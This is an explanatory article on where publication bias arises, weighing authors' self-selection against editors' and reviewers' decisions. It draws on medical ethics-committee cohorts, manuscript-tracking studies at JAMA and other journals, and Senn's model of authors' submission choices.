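# Whether publication bias comes from reviewers and editors or from authors' self-selection

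## What publication bias is and where in the process it can arise

Publication bias exists when a study's chance of being published depends on its result. Suppose two teams run equally careful trials of the same drug, and only one finds a benefit. If that team is more likely to be published, doctors who read the journals will think better of the drug than they should. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, cite evidence of a preference for significant results in economics, medicine, psychology, political science and sociology. It is much less settled who does the selecting. Authors may not submit a disappointing result, or editors and the reviewers who advise them (other researchers in the field, usually anonymous) may reject it, and in both cases the result is missing from the literature.

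### Positive and null results

A typical study compares patients who take a drug with patients who take a dummy pill. Even if the drug does nothing, the two groups will differ slightly by chance. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing and the other assumptions of the analysis held. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is 0.05 or less. A positive result is a significant result that supports the study's hypothesis. A null result is one that does not differ significantly from no effect; medical papers often call this a "negative" result.

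Economists tend to work with a test statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (roughly, how far off the estimate is likely to be). In a large sample, a p-value under 0.05 is equivalent to a test statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The significance threshold is only a convention, and the American Statistical Association warns against treating it as the line between true and false (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose*). A null result does not show that an effect is absent, since the study may have been too small to detect it. A researcher who studies a nonexistent effect will still get a significant result about once in 20 attempts (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014, *P-Curve*).

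P-hacking raises the odds of getting a statistically significant result. Anyone who analyses data has to decide which outliers to exclude, which outcome to look at and whether to collect more data. P-hacking means trying several of these options and reporting the ones that give a significant result. Simonsohn and colleagues suspect that people who do this usually stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, so that p-hacked results cluster just under that threshold, a pattern economists call "bunching".

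### The file drawer

Sterling (1959), in *Publication Decisions and their Possible Effects on Inferences*, saw some evidence that nonsignificant research was not being published in fields that rely on significance tests. Other investigators, unaware of the earlier failures, might then repeat a study until one of them got a significant result by chance and published it. Rosenthal (1979), in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, introduced the lasting image of unpublished studies sitting in file drawers. On what Rosenthal called the extreme view, journals contain the 5% of studies that are false positives, and the file drawers contain the other 95%.

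*The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* (Scargle, 1999) works through an extreme case in which 1,000 studies test an effect that does not exist and only the 50 with the highest values are published. Pooling those 50 gives a combined p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the effect is real. Rosenthal had proposed a check that estimates how many unpublished null studies it would take to cancel a published effect. Scargle objects that the check assumes the unpublished studies average exactly zero, even though publication has removed the highest values from that group. In the 1,000-study case, the check gives about 78 unpublished studies for each published one, while the true figure is 19. Neither calculation depends on whether authors withheld the studies or reviewers and editors rejected them.

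### From data to journal

Scargle lists fourteen steps between carrying out a study and its use in a pooled analysis, down to whether the author's institution agrees to pay the journal's page charges. For the question of who selects, seven are enough:

1. **Analysis.** The authors turn data into a result. P-hacking happens here.
2. **Write-up.** They decide whether the result is worth a paper.
3. **Submission.** They send the manuscript to a journal, or they don't.
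4. **Desk decision.** An editor either sends the paper to reviewers or rejects it without consulting them, which is a desk rejection.
5. **Review.** The reviewers report and recommend. The editor then rejects the paper or invites a revision.
6. **Revision.** The authors change the paper to satisfy the reviewers, who may look at it again before the editor decides.
7. **Resubmission elsewhere.** After a rejection the authors try another journal or give up. This step matters more than it might seem: Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, found that about 60 percent of the papers one economics journal rejected eventually came out somewhere else.

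The literature has no agreed names for the biases that arise on the way to publication. Dickersin (1990), in *The existence of publication bias and risk factors for its occurrence*, uses "publication bias" for all of them, whether investigators don't submit a study or reviewers and editors don't accept it. Brodeur and colleagues reserve the term for what reviewers and editors do and call what authors do "p-hacking", which would seem to include never submitting a study. Simonsohn and colleagues distinguish unreported studies (publication bias) from unreported analyses (p-hacking). *P-values* (2016) treats both as "researcher-driven publication bias". Cai and colleagues count discarding a failed experiment and rerunning it as a "fast" form of p-hacking.

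When Brodeur and colleagues suggest that publication bias is perhaps less prominent than feared, they mean bias from editors and reviewers, but a reader using Dickersin's broader definition would think they meant the file drawer too. The broad definition is better for asking who selects, because it doesn't settle the answer in advance. It covers both author self-selection, where authors see the result and decide not to write up or submit the study, and editorial selection, where editors' and reviewers' decisions about a submitted study depend on its result.

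### Splitting the bias into stages

A study has to pass every stage to reach print, so its chance of doing so is a product:

P(published | result) = P(written up | result) × P(submitted | written up, result) × P(accepted | submitted, result)

The vertical bar means "given". "Accepted" here means accepted by some journal eventually, so the last factor covers everything from the desk decision to resubmission elsewhere. Write the equation once for positive results and once for null results, divide one by the other, and the overall bias comes out as the product of three stage ratios:

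P(published | positive) / P(published | null) = write-up ratio × submission ratio × acceptance ratio

Here is an invented field in which 1,000 studies come out positive and 1,000 come out null.

| Stage | Positive results | Null results | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written up | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 2 |
| Submitted | 720 of 800 (90%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | 1.2 |
| Accepted | 360 of 720 (50%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 1.25 |
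| Published overall | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 3 |

A positive study in this field is three times as likely to be published as a null one, which is the product of the ratios at each stage (2 × 1.2 × 1.25). If journals accepted half of the null papers, as they do with positive ones, 150 null studies would be published and the overall ratio would fall only to 2.4. If authors instead wrote up null results as often as positive ones, and nothing else changed, 240 null studies would be published and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

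P-hacking does not quite fit this scheme, because it changes the result itself. If flexible analysis turns 100 of the null studies positive, the stage ratios do not change, but the journals carry 396 positive papers and 108 null ones instead of 360 and 120.

Acceptance rates can be misleading because editors see only the papers that authors choose to submit. Suppose authors submit a null result only when the study was large. The null papers that editors receive are then better, on average, than the positive ones, and an even-handed editor would accept them more often. In this case, equal acceptance rates would hide a preference for positive results.

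*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) notes that even if authors' behaviour is the larger contributor to publication bias, authors may just be responding sensibly to what editors prefer. The stage ratios locate the point at which null results drop out but don't explain why authors drop them.

### Why published papers alone cannot settle it

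The invented field could produce the same output if the bias came from journals instead. In this case, authors treat null and positive results alike, writing up 80% and submitting 90% of those, but journals accept half of the positive papers and only one in six of the null ones. The field again publishes 360 positive papers and 120 null papers, so a reader with a complete set of the journals could not tell the two cases apart. Nissen and colleagues encounter the same problem in their mathematical model of how claims become accepted facts. They give positive and null results separate probabilities of publication, find that only the ratio of the two matters, and do not try to divide it between authors and journals.

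The exact p-values in published papers also give some clues, mostly about p-hacking. If an effect does not exist and people only discard whole studies with p-values above 0.05, the remaining p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Heavy p-hacking makes them cluster just below 0.05. Simonsohn and colleagues built a test on this difference. But an even spread does not show whether authors or editors discarded the studies.

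Other tests compare the number of results just above the threshold with the number just below. An author who pushes a result over the threshold raises the count above it, and a journal that rejects insignificant results lowers the count below it, so both produce a jump at the threshold. Cai and colleagues say that methods designed to detect either p-hacking or selective publication often fail to distinguish them. Brodeur and colleagues add that peer review might even reduce the bunching above the threshold, if submitted manuscripts are more skewed than published ones.

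A count of studies taken before the selection under study breaks the tie. Regulators have such a count for drug trials. Nissen and colleagues recount a 2008 analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 38 positive studies, 37 were published as positive (97%), while only 3 of the 24 negative ones were published as negative (12.5%), a ratio of nearly eight. Another 5 of the negative studies were written up as positive. These counts cover only registration and publication, so they can't show whether journals rejected the missing trials or companies never submitted them. Finding that out requires tracing what happened in between, for instance by asking researchers what became of each of their funded survey experiments, or by examining an economics journal's submission files.

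### Why the stage matters for the remedy

Most proposed remedies act on particular stages. Pre-registration, in which researchers deposit their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, is aimed at p-hacking, but researchers can still choose not to write the paper. A public register of all trials, which Dickersin recommended for medicine, at least makes unpublished studies visible. Editors can tell reviewers to disregard statistical significance, which acts on the acceptance ratio but affects earlier stages only if authors hear of the policy and believe it. Under pre-results review, the journal judges a detailed proposal and commits to publishing the study before the results exist, so the result cannot affect acceptance. The guarantee of publication also leaves authors little reason to withhold a null result.

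Fixing one stage while leaving the others alone can also make the bias worse. In the model that Cai and colleagues analyse, journals favour significant results and authors can make small adjustments, known as p-hacking, to reach significance. When the journals' preference is strong, p-hacking brings the average published estimate closer to the truth. An adjusted result falls just past the threshold, whereas an unadjusted significant result for a weak effect is often a large overestimate produced by chance, so adding adjusted results lowers the average. Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have offset as much as 54% of the bias from selective publication in the literature on behavioural nudges, but made the bias 27% worse in the literature on development aid and growth. They do not recommend p-hacking, which still adds false positives, but a reform that removed it from the nudge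 literature without changing the journals' preference might well leave the average published estimate further from the truth.

### When the author is an AI system

Some AI systems now do the author's whole job. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a research agent that comes up with ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. An automated reviewer, a language model following a machine-learning conference's guidelines, then scores them. Such scores can also be used for training. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had a model write three versions of each paper, averaged the scores that simulated reviewers gave each version, and trained the model towards the highest-scoring version and away from the lowest. A human author has to guess what reviewers like, but this training builds the simulated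 reviewers' preferences directly into the model, so a bias at the acceptance stage could become a bias at the write-up stage.

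## Medical studies followed from ethics approval to publication

Ethics committees approve medical studies before anyone knows the results, so their files include the studies that never appear in journals. Researchers take every study that a committee approved in certain years and allow time for publication. They then ask the investigators what each study found, whether they submitted it for publication and whether it was published. A funder's list of grants works just as well. Epidemiologists call such a group of studies an inception cohort because researchers follow the studies from the start.

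Asking researchers to recall unpublished work works poorly without a list of approved studies. *The existence of publication bias and risk factors for its occurrence* describes a questionnaire sent to about 42,000 obstetricians and paediatricians. They reported 395 unpublished trials, but only 18 had finished more than two years earlier. The rest were still running or had finished too recently to expect publication.

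Many approved studies never produce a result. Blümle, Meerpohl and colleagues (2014), in *Fate of Clinical Research Studies after Ethical Approval*, followed 917 studies that an ethics committee in Freiburg, Germany, approved between 2000 and 2002. Researchers never started 110 of them and completed only 576 of the other 807. Analyses of publication bias usually leave out studies that were never started or completed, because they have no results to withhold.

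### What the main cohorts found

In *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013) collected 20 inception cohorts. The table shows four of the best known. The first three are medical. The fourth comes from a psychology department, where the researchers recorded how many studies with each type of result were submitted, but not how many were published.

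| Cohort | Significant results published | Other results published | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Unpublished studies never submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford ethics committee, 1984–87 | 93 of 154 (60%) | 45 of 131 (34%) | 2.32 (1.25 to 4.28) | 63% |
| Johns Hopkins review boards, 1980 | 260 of 314 (83%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 2.54 (1.63 to 3.94) | 118 of 124 (95%) |
| Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1979 | 121 of 124 (98%) | 63 of 74 (85%) | 12.30 (2.54 to 60) | 14 of 14 (100%) |
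| Psychology department, 1986–88 | 53 of 72 submitted (74%) | 2 of 45 submitted (4%) | not reported | 66 of 75 (88%) |

The odds of publication are the number of published studies divided by the number of unpublished ones. At Johns Hopkins they were 260 to 54 for significant results and 130 to 70 for the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.6, or 2.54 after adjustment for other features of the studies. An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of publication rates, which at Johns Hopkins was only 1.27. The NIH odds ratio of 12.30 is an extreme case. Nearly all the NIH trials were published, and the estimate depends on just 14 that weren't, 3 of which had significant results.

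Easterbrook and colleagues reported the Oxford cohort in 1991, in *Publication bias in clinical research*. Of the 487 projects they surveyed, investigators had analysed 285 by May 1990 and published about half of those. The Oxford cohort has the lowest share of never-submitted studies in the review. Investigators had submitted more than a third of its unpublished studies to a journal that had not accepted them.

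The Johns Hopkins epidemiologist Kay Dickersin and her colleagues Min and Meinert followed up 737 studies in *Factors influencing publication of research results* (1992). Investigators said that journals had rejected only 6 of the 124 unpublished studies. From this, Dickersin and colleagues concluded that, contrary to popular opinion, publication bias "originates primarily with investigators, not journal editors".

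Dickersin and Min went further in *Publication bias* (1993), which pooled four cohorts with 997 studies and found an odds ratio of 2.88. They attributed every failure to publish to the investigators. That seems too strong, given the six rejections at Johns Hopkins and the larger share of rejections in Oxford. It does hold for the NIH trials, where investigators had submitted none of the 14 unpublished studies. But that cohort counted abstracts and letters to the editor as publications, so a trial could qualify as published without a full article.

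For *Finding the Missing Science*, Cooper, DeNeve and Charlton (1997) asked 33 psychology researchers about 159 studies that their department's human-subjects committee had approved. The researchers had analysed the data in 121 of these. They wrote some kind of summary for 105, prepared 55 for submission and eventually published 41, with 5 more still in progress. That leaves 75 of the analysed studies unpublished. The researchers never submitted 66 of these and withdrew the other 9 after submission, citing a journal's rejection in 6 cases.

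Some cohorts showed no significant link between a study's results and its publication. Dwan and colleagues list a group of projects funded by Britain's National Health Service in which studies that showed an effect had lower odds of publication (odds ratio 0.53), but the difference was not significant. In an unpublished study of trials at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, 14 of 15 positive trials and 15 of 21 negative ones had been published, a difference that chance could explain. The team concluded that there was "limited evidence" of publication bias.

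### How much of the bias rejection could explain

In the cohorts with data on submission, Dwan and colleagues found that investigators had never submitted 63% to 100% of the unpublished studies, depending on the cohort. They infer that studies stay unpublished largely because nobody submits them. But these percentages don't separate studies with positive results from those with null results. If investigators withheld both kinds equally often and journals rejected only null papers, most unpublished studies could still be unsubmitted, even though all of the bias came from journals.

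Ruling this out would require the results of the rejected papers, which the published summaries of these cohorts don't give. At Johns Hopkins, though, there were too few rejections to matter much. Investigators there published 130 of the 200 studies without significant results, or 65%. At the 83% rate for significant results, they would have published about 166, so about 36 studies are missing. Journals rejected at most 6. Even if all 6 had null results, accepting them would have raised the publication rate for that group only to 68%. The acceptance ratio could therefore be no higher than about 1.05, and the combined ratio for write-up and submission would be at least 1.22.

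In the psychology cohort, researchers submitted only 2 of their 45 nonsignificant studies, so reviewers and editors had even less opportunity to reject null results.

A cohort of 66 AIDS trials in the same review gives much less clear evidence of where the bias arose. The publication rate was 74% for positive trials (20 of 27) and 41% for negative ones (16 of 39). Dwan and colleagues' percentages imply that investigators had not submitted 21 of the 30 unpublished trials and that journals had not accepted the other 9. If all 9 were negative, the acceptance ratio would be 1.56 and the submission ratio only 1.16, so most of the bias would come from the journals. If 7 of the 9 were positive, all of it would come from the investigators. Some of the 9 may still have been under review at the time of the count.

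The AIDS cohort is also the only one in the review with data on whether a paper's result affected its progress after submission. Investigators submitted positive trials a median of 1.0 year after completion and negative ones after 1.6 years. Once submitted, positive trials took 0.8 years to appear and negative trials 1.1. The longer wait after submission could mean that editors and reviewers were less keen on negative trials, but authors who were slower to revise them would also produce it.

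Such delays also affect the size of the measured bias. *Publication bias*, Stern and Simes's 1997 follow-up of 748 studies submitted to a hospital ethics committee in Sydney, found a median time to publication of 4.8 years for positive studies and 8.0 years for negative ones. The Oxford survey took place only about three years after the last approvals, so some of the null results it counted as unpublished may have been published later.

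### The reasons investigators gave

In 1987 Dickersin and colleagues asked 318 authors of published trials whether they had taken part in any unpublished ones. The 156 who replied reported 271 unpublished trials. According to *The existence of publication bias and risk factors for its occurrence*, which reprints the survey's results, 55% of the published trials favoured the new treatment, compared with 14% of the completed unpublished ones.

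The authors gave these reasons for 204 of the unpublished trials:

| Reason | Trials |
|---|---|
| Negative results | 58 (28%) |
| Article intended, in progress or in peer review | 25 (12%) |
| Lack of interest | 24 (12%) |
| Problems with sample size | 23 (11%) |
| Side effects | 13 (6%) |
| Problems with an outside group | 10 (5%) |
| Poor methods | 9 (4%) |
| Controversy | 5 (2%) |
| Unknown or blank | 37 (18%) |

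Dickersin concludes from the survey that trials went unpublished mainly because investigators didn't write them up. The list of reasons supports this less strongly than it appears to, because it doesn't include rejection by a journal. An investigator whose negative trial had been rejected would presumably have been counted under "negative results".

Later surveys did ask about rejection. Song, Loke and Hooper reviewed 54 of them in *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?* (2014). About half of these surveys started from conference abstracts rather than from an ethics committee's files. In the median survey, investigators had never submitted 85% of their unpublished studies. They gave lack of time or low priority as the reason for not publishing 33%, unimportant or negative results for 12%, and rejection by a journal for 6%.

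### Whether the reasons can bear the conclusion

This evidence relies on investigators' own accounts, often given years later. Cooper and colleagues warn that people tend to explain their failures in flattering ways, which could lead investigators to overreport or underreport rejections. Blaming a journal is an easy excuse, so the fact that few investigators did so is fairly good evidence that rejections were rare. But some people would rather say they lost interest than admit that nobody wanted the paper.

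Researchers in the psychology cohort submitted 74% of their significant studies but only 2 of their 45 nonsignificant ones (4%). Yet when they explained why a study went no further than analysis or a summary, they cited a lack of significant results only about 16 times. "Publication not an aim" was a more common answer. This was true in some cases, since a number of the studies were class projects. Still, the gap in submission rates suggests that results influenced these decisions more often than the researchers said.

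Researchers' reports of design problems deserve similar caution. In eight cases, researchers said they had not written a summary because of such problems, but in all eight they also gave a reason unrelated to method, most often that the results were uninteresting or not significant. Cooper and colleagues point out that a disappointing result may lead a researcher to look for flaws.

Nissen and colleagues raised a harder problem, which is that authors may be responding to what editors prefer. An author who drops a null paper for that reason may tell an interviewer that the study was low priority. Song and colleagues found that investigators cited fear of rejection for a median of 12% of unpublished studies, twice the figure for actual rejection. They suggest that rejection may be rare partly because authors hold back papers they expect journals to reject. They found no direct evidence on why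 authors expected rejection.

A study's result can also be related to its quality. A small trial is more likely to miss a real effect, and it may be less worth publishing whatever it finds. In Dickersin's 1987 survey, unpublished trials had a median of 24 patients, compared with 68 in a sample of published trials. If small size fully explained why trials that find no effect are published less often, authors and editors could both be selecting on quality alone.

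The Johns Hopkins data are evidence against that explanation. Publication was not associated with sample size, the presence of a comparison group or the type of study, and it remained associated with significant results after adjustment. Dickersin also describes a 1980 study of drug trials submitted to regulators in Finland and Sweden, in which the published and unpublished reports were about equal in overall quality.

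In Easterbrook and colleagues' Oxford study, Dwan and colleagues report, the odds ratio was 3.79 for observational and laboratory studies but 0.84 for randomised trials, with an interval from 0.34 to 2.09. The Oxford study therefore found no sign of publication bias in the most rigorous type of study. By contrast, Dickersin and Min's pooled analysis found an odds ratio of 8.72 for randomised trials, though its interval runs from 1.91 to 39.81. The size of the bias in randomised trials is therefore very uncertain.

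### Non-publication in later studies

Inception cohorts are always somewhat out of date, because researchers have to wait years for the studies to be finished and published. Dwan and colleagues note that even the newest cohorts in their 2013 review covered trials that had begun a decade earlier. In the cohorts reported in the ten years before the review, on average fewer than half of the studies had been published.

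Public trial registers now offer another list of studies to follow. *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research* (Dickersin and Chalmers, 2010) traces proposals for an international register back to 1986, but it took a scandal to create one. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for suppressing evidence of possible harm from its antidepressant paroxetine. A group of leading medical editors then announced that their journals would consider only trials registered before patients were enrolled.

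Registration doesn't guarantee publication. Discover's *How Well Do Drugs Work?* reports that more than half of a sample of trials funded by the US government were still unpublished 30 months after completion. Studies in the Sydney cohort often took longer than that to be published, so some of these trials probably came out later.

*Barriers towards the publication of academic drug trials*, a follow-up of trials approved by the Danish Medicines Agency, found that delay was also the usual explanation. Investigators answered questions about 20 unpublished trials and could give more than one reason for each. They said that they were still analysing the data for 11 trials, were preparing a manuscript for 11, and lacked time for 9. A literature search found publications for 17 of the 41 trials whose investigators did not answer the questionnaire.

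Song and colleagues report that the Health Technology Assessment Programme, a British funder, published 98% of the studies it funded after 2002. The programme withholds 10% of a project's money until the researchers deliver a full report, which it then publishes in its own journal. Authors therefore have a reason to write and little fear of rejection. Because the programme combines the two, its success doesn't show whether studies had gone unpublished because authors lacked a reason to write or because they feared rejection.

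## Manuscripts submitted to JAMA and other medical journals

Investigators in the ethics-approval cohorts rarely blamed journals for their unpublished studies, but they had submitted few null results for journals to reject. To see how editors treat null results, researchers have to track every manuscript submitted to a journal and compare how often the editors accept those with positive and null results. This measures the acceptance ratio directly, but only for that journal's decisions.

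### The JAMA study

In *Publication bias in editorial decision making* (2002), Olson, Rennie and colleagues followed 745 manuscripts submitted to *JAMA* between February 1996 and August 1999. All of them reported controlled trials, in which researchers assign participants to an intervention or a comparison group and compare the results. Olson and colleagues called a result positive if the difference between groups on the trial's primary outcome had a p-value below 0.05. Taken literally, this rule would also count a trial as positive if the new treatment did significantly worse.

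| Result | Submitted | Published | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 383 | 78 | 20.4% |
| Negative | 341 | 51 | 15.0% |
| Unclear | 21 | 4 | 19.0% |
| All | 745 | 133 | 17.9% |

JAMA's acceptance ratio was 1.36 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.88). After adjustment for study characteristics and quality indicators, the odds ratio was 1.30 (0.87 to 1.96). Olson and colleagues correctly concluded that they had not found a statistically significant difference.

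In *Bad Pharma*, as quoted in the statistician Stephen Senn's *Misunderstanding publication bias* (2012), Ben Goldacre cites the JAMA data as showing no difference and says that journals "seem blameless". This treats a null result as proof of no effect. The acceptance rates for positive and negative trials differed by 5.4 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from roughly zero to 11 points. If JAMA had accepted negative trials as often as positive ones, it would have published about 69 of them instead of 51.

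A companion paper, *Association Between Time Interval to Publication and Statistical Significance* (2002), looked for publication delay among the 133 manuscripts that JAMA accepted. The median time from submission to publication was 7.8 months for positive trials and 7.6 months for negative ones (p = 0.44). In the cohort of AIDS trials, by contrast, negative results took longer to appear after submission. These findings needn't conflict, because if several journals reject a null paper before one accepts it, the lost time can show up in a cohort of trials but not in the accepting journal's records.

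### Drug trials at eight journals

van Lent, Overbeke and Out (2014), in *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias*, expected to find that journals were less likely to publish negative trials. They asked the editors of six major general medical journals for access to their files, and the *BMJ* agreed. They added seven European specialty journals, five of which belong to the BMJ's publisher. Of 15,972 manuscripts submitted between January 2010 and April 2012, 472 reported randomised trials of drugs.

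Their definition of a positive result was narrower than JAMA's because the primary result had to be significant and support the drug under test. Trials designed to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one were an exception, and counted as positive if the treatments turned out equivalent.

The journals published 60 of 287 positive manuscripts (20.9%) and 38 of 185 negative ones (20.5%). The adjusted odds ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.66. Van Lent and colleagues also found that editors rejected 47.0% of the positive manuscripts and 46.5% of the negative ones without peer review, and another 31.7% and 33.0% after it. There was no sign of a preference for positive results at either step.

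The individual journals look less even:

| Journal | Positive manuscripts published | Negative manuscripts published |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ | 6 of 50 (12.0%) | 8 of 44 (18.2%) |
| Annals of the Rheumatic Diseases | 25 of 37 (67.6%) | 8 of 19 (42.1%) |
| British Journal of Ophthalmology | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 2 of 7 (28.6%) |
| Diabetologia | 10 of 88 (11.4%) | 6 of 47 (12.8%) |
| Gut | 6 of 39 (15.4%) | 5 of 22 (22.7%) |
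| Heart | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) |
| Journal of Hepatology | 7 of 28 (25.0%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) |
| Thorax | 3 of 16 (18.8%) | 1 of 20 (5.0%) |

Six of the eight journals accepted negative trials at a higher rate. *Annals of the Rheumatic Diseases* accepted positive trials at a higher rate and supplied 25 of the 60 positive papers. Without it, the remaining seven journals accepted 14% of positive manuscripts and 18% of negative ones. These counts are too small to show that the rheumatology editors were biased or that the others preferred null results. But the totals are nearly equal partly by luck, and they don't show that each of the eight journals treated the two kinds of trial alike.

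The differences by sponsor are much larger. "Industry-supported" here means that a company gave money or drugs, or that some authors worked for a company. "Industry-sponsored" means that the manuscript named a company as the sponsor, or that the company paying for the trial took part in the design, analysis or writing.

| Sponsor | Positive manuscripts published | Negative manuscripts published | All published |
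|---|---|---|---|
| No industry involvement | 14 of 138 (10.1%) | 13 of 75 (17.3%) | 12.7% |
| Industry-supported | 14 of 71 (19.7%) | 13 of 78 (16.7%) | 18.1% |
| Industry-sponsored | 32 of 78 (41.0%) | 12 of 32 (37.5%) | 40.0% |

Company-sponsored trials were about three times as likely to be accepted as trials with no company involvement, regardless of their results. Much of that gap seems to come from other features of the trials. Large trials and multicentre trials were accepted more often, and after adjustment for these and other characteristics, the advantage of industry sponsorship was no longer statistically significant (odds ratio 1.79, confidence interval 0.90 to 3.58).

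van Lent and colleagues infer that publication bias may arise mainly before submission. Part of their case is that positive manuscripts outnumbered negative ones, 61% to 39%. That argument is weak, because the share of positive results among submissions means little without the share among completed studies. Song, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2009), in *Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts*, supply a rough comparison. In the cohorts they reviewed that followed studies from the start, 63% had positive results. The drug trials were no more positive than that, and only 51% of JAMA's submissions were positive. Fields and definitions differ, so this doesn't show that the authors of trials withheld nothing. The case that they do withhold null results has to rest on the ethics cohorts.

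### Three other studies and a pooled estimate

Lee, Boyd and colleagues (2006), in *Predictors of publication*, followed 1,107 manuscripts of all designs at the *BMJ*, the *Lancet* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Editors rejected 70% without review and accepted 68 (6%). Papers with significant results were no more likely to be accepted (odds ratio 0.83), but the confidence interval (0.34 to 1.96) is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction. Of the accepted papers that Lee and colleagues could classify by significance, 35 had significant results and about seven did not.

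The other two studies concern the American edition of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*. Lynch and colleagues reported in 2007 that positive studies were no more likely to be accepted than negative ones. Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008), in *Publication Bias in Orthopaedic Research*, had three blinded reviewers grade the findings of 855 manuscripts as positive, neutral or negative. The journal accepted 21.3% of the positive manuscripts and 23.0% of the neutral or negative ones. Okike and colleagues told researchers to submit neutral and negative studies "confident that the likelihood of acceptance will not be influenced" by the direction of the findings.

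One of Song and colleagues' own subgroups makes that advice look too confident. Among 156 manuscripts with a high level of evidence, the journal accepted 37% of the positive ones, 36% of the neutral ones and 5% of the negative ones (p = 0.02). Neutral findings are presumably the closest to what other studies call null, and they were accepted about as often as positive ones. Combining neutral and negative manuscripts hides the much lower acceptance rate for negative ones. However, a subgroup this small could easily mislead, and a single significant difference among several comparisons is weak evidence.

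Song and colleagues pooled the four studies available in 2009 (JAMA, the three general journals and the two orthopaedic ones) and got an odds ratio of 1.06 (interval 0.80 to 1.39). Adding the later drug trials by simple weighting would move this only to about 1.05 (0.83 to 1.33). The pooled odds ratio was 2.78 (2.10 to 3.69) in 12 cohorts that followed studies from the start, and 1.70 (1.44 to 2.02) in cohorts that began with conference abstracts. The association between results and publication is thus weaker in cohorts that start following studies later, which is the best argument that authors do most of the selecting.

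### Whether the data show that editors are neutral

An odds ratio of 1.06 is compatible with both neutral editors and a preference large enough to matter. If a journal accepts 20% of null papers, the ends of the pooled interval correspond to accepting about 17% or about 26% of positive papers. At the upper end, the acceptance ratio would be 1.29, about the same as the ratio of publication rates for the whole Johns Hopkins cohort, from approval to print.

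The effect on the literature also depends on what authors do after a rejection. If every journal accepts 25% of positive papers and 20% of null ones, and all authors try up to three journals, 58% of positive papers and 49% of null ones are eventually published. The ratio of the positive rate to the null rate falls from 1.25 to 1.18. If researchers with null results instead give up after one rejection, only 20% of null papers are published, while the figure for positive papers stays at 58%. Song and colleagues raise the possibility that resubmission depends on the result, which studies at a single journal can't detect.

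The editors may also have behaved unusually well because they were being studied. van Lent and colleagues note that most of the earlier studies were prospective, so editors and reviewers may have known about them. Drummond Rennie, the JAMA study's second author, was a deputy editor at the journal. The drug-trial study avoids this problem because van Lent and colleagues examined the files after the decisions had been made. But its journals had agreed to open those files, and van Lent and colleagues concede that these journals may already have had a policy of ignoring the direction of results.

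The journals studied are also all selective and well known. Authors may save large, careful trials for them and send small ones elsewhere. If editors are most likely to reject small null studies, their bias would occur mostly at journals that nobody has examined in this way.

For *What do the JAMA editors say when they discuss manuscripts* (Dickersin, Ssemanda and colleagues, 2007), Kay Dickersin sat in on 12 of JAMA's editorial meetings in early 2003 and took notes on the discussion of 102 manuscripts. The editors also wrote down their reasons for and against each manuscript. Of the 2,376 phrases that the team classified, only 48 (2%) concerned whether results were positive or negative, while 481 concerned research design and methods.

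That is mildly reassuring, but the editors knew what the project was about and had already rejected most submissions before the meetings. In 2003 JAMA received 5,064 manuscripts, and its editors discussed about 940 of them. An editor who finds a null result dull may also call the paper uninteresting, and Dickersin's team put such remarks in a separate category, which contained 95 phrases.

### When authors submit only their best null papers

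Equal acceptance rates in these studies can hide a bias if the submitted null papers are better than the positive ones, a problem that larger samples and unsuspecting editors would not fix. Senn argues that the null papers probably are better, because authors decide what to submit partly by guessing what editors will accept.

In Senn's illustration, a journal is more likely to accept better papers, but at any given quality it favors positive papers over null ones. Authors submit only if they think their chance of acceptance is at least 20%. On a quality scale from 0 to 100, a positive study then needs a score of about 46 to be worth submitting, and a null study about 66. Studies at those cut-offs have the same 20% chance of acceptance, even though the journal discriminates against null results.

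A follow-up, Senn (2013), in *Authors are also reviewers*, puts the author's decision as an inequality. Let P(q, Y) be the chance of acceptance for a study of quality q and result Y, R(Y) the reward for publishing it and C(Y) the cost of submitting it. Submission is worthwhile when

P(q, Y) × R(Y) > C(Y), or equivalently P(q, Y) > C(Y) / R(Y)

If a publication is worth five times the effort of submitting, authors need at least a 20% chance of acceptance to make submitting worthwhile. If a null paper earns less credit and is worth only four times the effort, they need 25%. Among papers barely worth submitting, null ones would then have a higher acceptance rate than positive ones, even if editors were biased against null results.

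This determines the chance of acceptance only for papers that are just worth submitting. Average acceptance rates also depend on how many papers are well above the cut-off, as Senn acknowledges. For a simpler example of how the averages can be equal, suppose authors submit 100 positive studies, 50 strong and 50 weak, but submit only the strong null studies, of which there are also 50.

| Submitted papers | Number | Acceptance rate |
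|---|---|---|
| Strong positive | 50 | 40% |
| Weak positive | 50 | 10% |
| All positive | 100 | 25% |
| Strong null | 50 | 25% |

The journal is 15 percentage points less likely to accept a strong paper if its result is null, an odds ratio of 2.0 in favor of positive results. This difference doesn't show in the totals, because the journal accepts a quarter of all papers with positive results and a quarter of all papers with null results.

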